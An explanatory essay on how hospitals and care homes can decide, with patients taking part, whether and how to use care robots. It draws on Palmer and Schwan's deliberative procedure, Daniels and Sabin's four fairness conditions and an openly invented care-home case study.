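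**What changed in the robot as a result?** The maker should be able to list what participants asked for, what it did about each request and why it refused some. It should then show participants the list so they can say whether it is accurate. The kind of change matters more than the number. If residents asked for a camera they could switch off and got a friendlier colour instead, the maker listened only when it was easy to do so. A list without any changes is also suspicious, because the designers are unlikely to have got everything right before speaking to any patients.

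## What procedure should a hospital or care home follow?

A robot that patients helped to design may still be wrong for a particular ward. The hospital or care home has to decide whether to use the robot and, if so, where it may go and what it may do there. Palmer and Schwan, who criticised lists of principles as ambiguous, unranked and incomplete, propose a procedure for deciding this. The procedure has some gaps, and a hospital could fill most of them by borrowing from an older account of fair decisions in healthcare.

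### Why the decision matters when the robot is already finished

University hospitals and academic medical centres make up almost 5% of US hospitals, according to Palmer and Schwan. Most of the others probably can't develop their own AI, so they buy it from companies, but they still have a lot of control over how it affects people. The same robot might make residents lonelier in one home and give them more privacy and independence in another. Palmer and Schwan also describe a machine that lets immobile patients feed themselves. The patient still gets dinner but loses the company of the nurse who used to feed them. The maker can't do much about that, but the hospital could ask the nurse to sit with the patient anyway.

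Patients currently have little part in such decisions. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* covers 36 US research centres, 21 of which also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders helped make decisions about generative AI at 94.4% of the centres, while nurses, patients and community representatives took part significantly less often. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Patients want a say over AI in their care* reports a Pew survey in which 63% of people wanted more say over the use of AI in their care.

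A committee of administrators and doctors may mean well and still miss what patients care about, because it has to imagine their concerns. Palmer and Schwan compare it to central planners who lack the local information they need to match supply with demand. For example, a doctor who visits a care home once a week may not know that a resident takes out her hearing aids after lunch, when the robot would come round.

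Even if the committee knows about a concern, it may give that concern too little weight when addressing it would conflict with the budget or with doctors' interests. Prestige can also distort the decision. Seven of the nine participants Bai and colleagues interviewed thought robots would affect people's impression of a hospital, and one associated robots with "a better place". A manager who wants to impress visiting families has a reason to put the robot in the entrance hall, whether or not the residents like it there.

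Hospitals sometimes give patients little say in decisions because they expect patients to be biased or believe they don't understand medicine. *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals* (Barasa, Molyneux and colleagues, 2014) found both reasons in a review of 24 studies. But professionals also argue for their own interests. At one Ugandan hospital in the review, the children's department received almost 40% of the emergencies, yet the surgical department got priority because it had more prestige and its managers were better at lobbying.

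### Palmer and Schwan's procedure

Palmer and Schwan call their approach "participatory deliberative conservatism". Patients and carers take part, the participants discuss their reasons, and existing law and medical ethics limit what they can decide. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Gather concerns.** A small pilot committee brings together nurses, doctors, administrators, other carers, current or former patients, and representatives of the developer. It lists practical questions, such as whether the touchscreen works with gloves on, and moral ones, such as whether patients feel that the robot invades their privacy or protects it. Because a few people can't represent everyone, the committee then uses interviews, focus groups or surveys to hear from more people in each group.
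2. **Find and rank the values.** The committee discusses what lies behind each concern. Nurses who fear losing time with patients, for example, may be defending the value of caring. The committee then puts the values in a provisional order.
3. **Decide whether and how to use the robot.** The committee asks whether the robot would serve these values better than current arrangements do. If it can't find an acceptable way to use the robot, the process ends there. Otherwise it writes a policy, defines success, and chooses how and how often to measure it.
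4. **Monitor and revise.** The committee introduces the robot, looks for unintended effects, meets regularly and adjusts the policy.

IEEE 7000 also turns people's concerns into ranked values, but it guides the team that designs a product. Palmer and Schwan write for the buyer of an existing product, who can mainly change the conditions of use.

They argue that compromise is easier when people look for the value behind each person's position. Suppose a nurse insists on feeding every patient herself and a manager wants the machine to do it. If the nurse mainly wants patients not to eat alone, she could keep them company while the machine feeds them.

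This step carries a risk that Palmer and Schwan don't discuss. Once the concern "nurses need time with patients" has been restated as the value "caring", a manager can argue that the robot's cheerful greeting is caring too. The committee should keep each original concern next to the value it stands for, and check the policy against both.

The developer's representatives know how the robot works, but their company wants to sell it. They could answer questions and then leave before the committee discusses its decision.

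### Who has the last word?

The committee works out the policy, but Palmer and Schwan leave final authority with clinicians and administrators, because patients might want something that breaks the law, goes against good medical practice, does little for anyone's health or costs too much. Clinicians and administrators are also responsible if the robot harms someone.

The obvious objection is that this isn't very inclusive, because the same people still hold the power. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* argues that participation will remain only consultation unless patients' contributions have a defined route to a decision. A committee has no such route if the manager ignores the policy it spent four months agreeing on.

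Palmer and Schwan compare their procedure to a constitutional democracy, where the public has a say in policy within limits set by a more basic legal framework. Residents could not vote to have the robot film an unwilling neighbour, for example.

This is a good argument for having limits but a poor one for letting administrators apply them alone. Citizens can vote out their government, and independent courts interpret the constitution, but care home residents can't vote out their manager. She could reject any proposal she disliked by calling it unaffordable.

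A fairer arrangement would let administrators overrule the committee only for reasons of law, safety, professional duty or cost. They would have to give their reasons in writing, and someone outside the institution could review them. It should also be harder to overrule a refusal of a robot than a request for one, because providing a robot requires the home to spend money and accept new risks, while keeping robots out of residents' bedrooms usually requires neither.

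### What happens when patients join the committee

The best evidence on this comes from a Canadian trial about other healthcare decisions. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) describes how six communities in Quebec each chose priorities for improving the care of chronic illness. The researchers first asked 83 patients across all six communities to vote on their priorities. They then randomly assigned three communities to make the final choice with patients and three to leave it to professionals.

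Involving patients brought patients' and professionals' priorities closer together. The correlation between them rose from 0.27 to 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement) where patients took part, compared with a rise from 0.18 to 0.19 elsewhere. Patients ranked getting a timely appointment as their second most important priority, but none of the professionals who worked without patients chose it.

During the discussions, patients also moved away from "respect and empathy", which had received little support from professionals. They may have heard good reasons to choose something else, or they may have deferred to people with more status. This shift is worrying for decisions about robots, because patients may notice a robot's manner and professionals may overlook it. Of the 83 patients who voted at the start, 12 had only a primary-school education, but none of the 17 who joined the discussions did.

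Confident speakers can dominate in other ways. Cochrane's *What are consumers and health providers' views and experiences* (2023) reviews 33 studies of formal partnerships between patients and professionals. Jargon and professional status intimidated some patients, and others grew frustrated when professionals controlled the agenda or patients had no power to make decisions. *A Hierarchy of Power*, a study of an English body that bought local health services, found that the body controlled who joined and whose knowledge counted.

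Committees can reduce these problems. Boivin and colleagues gave patients a full day of preparation, hired a skilled moderator and showed professionals the results of the patients' vote before the discussion. A hospital should also invite several patients, since one person facing eight professionals will find it hard to disagree. It should record what patients said before the meeting so it can ask why if a concern disappears.

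Following this procedure costs money, and small institutions may struggle to pay. In the Canadian trial, involving patients cost $9,427 per community, which made the process 17% more expensive, and reaching agreement took 10% longer. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey of 182 hospital leaders in which small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8% at large health systems.

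A small clinic doesn't need the full procedure for a robot that carries clean sheets. If the robot talks to patients, the clinic could share a committee and technical tests with other clinics, but it should still ask its own patients what they think. Even a modest survey can be useful. *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that UC Davis Health in California asked patients for their views before introducing software that writes up doctors' appointments. The health system then prioritized telling patients in person, required recordings to be deleted within ten days, and let patients opt out.

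Larger hospitals can afford a permanent patient panel. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, describe one at Stanford Health Care, where 14 patients receive basic training in AI and meet monthly to discuss the ethics of particular tools. Ethicists combine the patients' views with those of clinicians and developers, then make recommendations to the hospital's leaders. Mello and colleagues report that, after a year, the patients had given useful advice without delaying the assessments of the tools. This is encouraging, but the report comes from people who took part in the programme, and the hospital had outside research funding.

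There is much less evidence that involving patients leads to better care. Boivin and colleagues did not measure whether the new priorities changed treatment. Cochrane's *When healthcare consumers (patients, carers and family members) and healthcare providers work together* (2021) reviewed five trials with 16,257 health service users and found too little reliable evidence to tell whether partnership had any effect.

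*Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* (Wiles, Kay and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range of activities and is more positive. It reviews 23 trials, all with a moderate or high risk of bias. In four large trials, involving the public in services for pregnant women reduced deaths among newborns, though not among mothers. In other trials, patients helped produce clearer information leaflets.

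The main reason to include patients on the committee is that they will have to live with the robot. The Canadian trial also suggests that professionals alone would choose differently. Evidence about leaflets and maternity care doesn't show that a committee with patients will choose better robots, but this isn't a reason to leave patients out.

### Four conditions for a fair decision

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed their account for a harder problem, which is how a health system should decide what to pay for when it can't afford everything. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an article also called *Accountability for reasonableness*, set out four conditions, which a care home could apply to a robot as follows:

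- **Publicity.** The home tells everyone what it has decided and why, including residents who can't read a notice.
- **Relevance.** It relies on reasons that the people affected can accept as relevant. "The robot frightens some residents" is one. "The manager's brother sells them" is not.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the home changes it if new evidence or a better argument comes up.
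- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the home meets the other three conditions.

Badano (2018) explains that Daniels draws on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is just because a fair process produced it. A lottery, for example, has no correct winner other than the person whose ticket is drawn. Decisions about robots differ somewhat, because a home could meet all four conditions and still choose a robot that can't understand residents with slurred speech. Daniels and Sabin allow for such cases by requiring that decisions not be discriminatory, whatever the process.

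The conditions also don't settle which of two relevant reasons should take priority. Privacy and safety are both relevant to a camera in a bedroom, so the home still needs a way to rank them. Palmer and Schwan provide one. Their procedure includes regular review but lacks an appeal for individual residents, a duty to publish reasons and an outside check on the people in charge, all of which the four conditions supply. Carmen Ng's proposal lets a patient object when a robot makes her wait. This appeal is faster but applies to a single decision, whereas an appeal under the four conditions can change the policy.

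Daniels and Sabin report that health systems in Canada, the UK, New Zealand and Sweden use their framework, as do parts of the US system. It also influenced how NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, takes account of social values.

Hospitals have found the four conditions harder to put into practice. In the studies that Barasa and colleagues reviewed, every hospital assessed against the conditions failed on relevance, because personal relationships, politics and powers of persuasion affected the decisions. Hospitals generally shared their decisions only with the people who had taken part, and didn't explain the reasons. Only four of 12 studies found a formal way to appeal. In the other eight, unhappy staff went directly to the chief executive, which does little to help patients. A study from Chile found that a culture that discouraged disagreement made appeals harder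 to introduce.

These studies date from before 2013 and mostly concern large hospitals, so they may not describe care homes well. But they suggest that adopting the four conditions on paper achieves little. A home needs to name the person who handles complaints, set a deadline for replies and give someone outside the home the power to step in.

### A care home considers companion robots

Larchfield is an invented care home with 60 residents. Its manager wants to buy two robots that chat, play music and run quizzes, because the weekends are dull and she has few staff on duty then.

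Larchfield sets up a committee of three residents, a resident's daughter, two care workers, a nurse, the activities organiser and the manager. Each member writes down their concerns before the first discussion. Care workers then visit the other residents, bringing picture cards for those who find it hard to speak. Of the 60 residents, 19 would like to try a robot, 15 don't want one in their bedrooms and 10 don't mind either way. The other 16 can't give a clear answer, so staff agree to watch how they react and to move the robot away from anyone who seems upset.

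The committee hears five main concerns:

- Edith thinks the robot will replace the activities organiser, whose visits she looks forward to.
- Tomasz, who has slurred his words since a stroke, expects the robot to ignore him.
- The daughter wants the robot to record her mother's conversations so that staff can check for signs of depression. Her mother is horrified.
- A care worker worries that residents will grow fond of the robot and then lose it. Leineweber and colleagues list the withdrawal of a helpful robot among the hazards in their review.
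- The nurse points out that the charging station would block a handrail.

**The values.** Moving the charging station solves the last problem. The argument about recording takes longer to settle. The daughter explains that she wants someone to notice if her mother's mood drops, because nobody did last winter. A care worker offers to ask the mother about her mood every week and, with the mother's permission, tell the daughter, who then drops her request.

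The committee ranks human company first, followed by privacy, equal access, enjoyment and cost. The manager would have ranked cost higher, but she accepts the order as long as Larchfield can cancel the contract.

**The conditions of use.** Larchfield decides to rent one robot for three months instead of buying two. The policy has these rules:

- The robot stays in the lounge unless a resident invites it to her room, and the lounge is free of robots every morning.
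- The robot stores no recordings.
- Staff must spend an average of at least 45 minutes a week talking with each resident, not counting conversation during washing and dressing. The current average is 50 minutes.
- The robot must not misunderstand more than 10% of what any group of residents says, and the gap between groups must not exceed five percentage points.
- The maker must give three months' notice before it ends the service.

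The committee also wanted the robot to hand out biscuits. The nurse overruled this because several residents could choke on them, and the manager wrote the reason into the policy.

Before the trial, 25 residents who speak clearly and 10 whose speech is impaired each say 20 ordinary phrases to the robot. It misunderstands 30 of the first group's 500 phrases (6%) and 36 of the second group's 200 (18%). The 12-point gap is far too large, but the robot would have passed if the only requirement were an overall error rate of at most 10%, because its overall rate is 9.4%.

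The maker changes the robot to give residents longer to answer and to check what it heard. In a second test the error rates are 5% and 9%, and the trial begins. Ten residents are too few for Larchfield to draw conclusions about people with impaired speech elsewhere, but these ten are the people who will use the robot at Larchfield.

A notice by the lounge door gives the robot's rules and the reasons for them, and care workers read it aloud to anyone who can't see it. Residents can send the robot away at any time without appealing. If they object to a rule, the deputy manager must reply within three days. They can then appeal to an outside panel, made up of an advocate from a local charity and the manager of another home. The panel can suspend a rule or the whole trial.

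In the fifth week, Tomasz complains that the robot goes to whoever calls it first. It now recognises his speech well enough, but by the time he gets the words out, it is talking to somebody else. The deputy manager replies that the rule is the same for everyone. Tomasz appeals, and the panel finds from the robot's log that six residents, all of whom speak clearly, had 12 of its 20 hours that week.

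The panel finds that the rule puts people with impaired speech at an unjustified disadvantage and suspends it. The committee replaces it with a board where residents can book 20 minutes by putting up a card with their name. The error limit could not have revealed this problem because it applied only to how well the robot understood people once it was listening to them.

**The review.** After three months, the committee compares the results with its limits:

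| Measure | Before the trial | Limit | After three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff conversation with each resident per week | 50 minutes | At least 45 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Errors with clear speech | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Errors with impaired speech | 9% | 10%, and no more than 5 points above the other group | 9% |

The care workers say they tend to leave the lounge when the robot is running because the residents look busy. Edith had predicted something like this. The manager replies that people are enjoying themselves. Twenty-three residents use the robot every week, and two women who had hardly spoken to each other now make fun of it together.

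The committee ranked human company above enjoyment, so it changes the policy. A care worker must now stay in the lounge and join in whenever the robot is running. The manager could overrule the change because of its cost, but she would have to publish her figures. She decides to try it. Larchfield extends the rental by three months and will return the robot if staff conversation is still below 45 minutes. Care workers tell the residents at the start of the extension, so that those who have grown fond of the robot know they may lose it.
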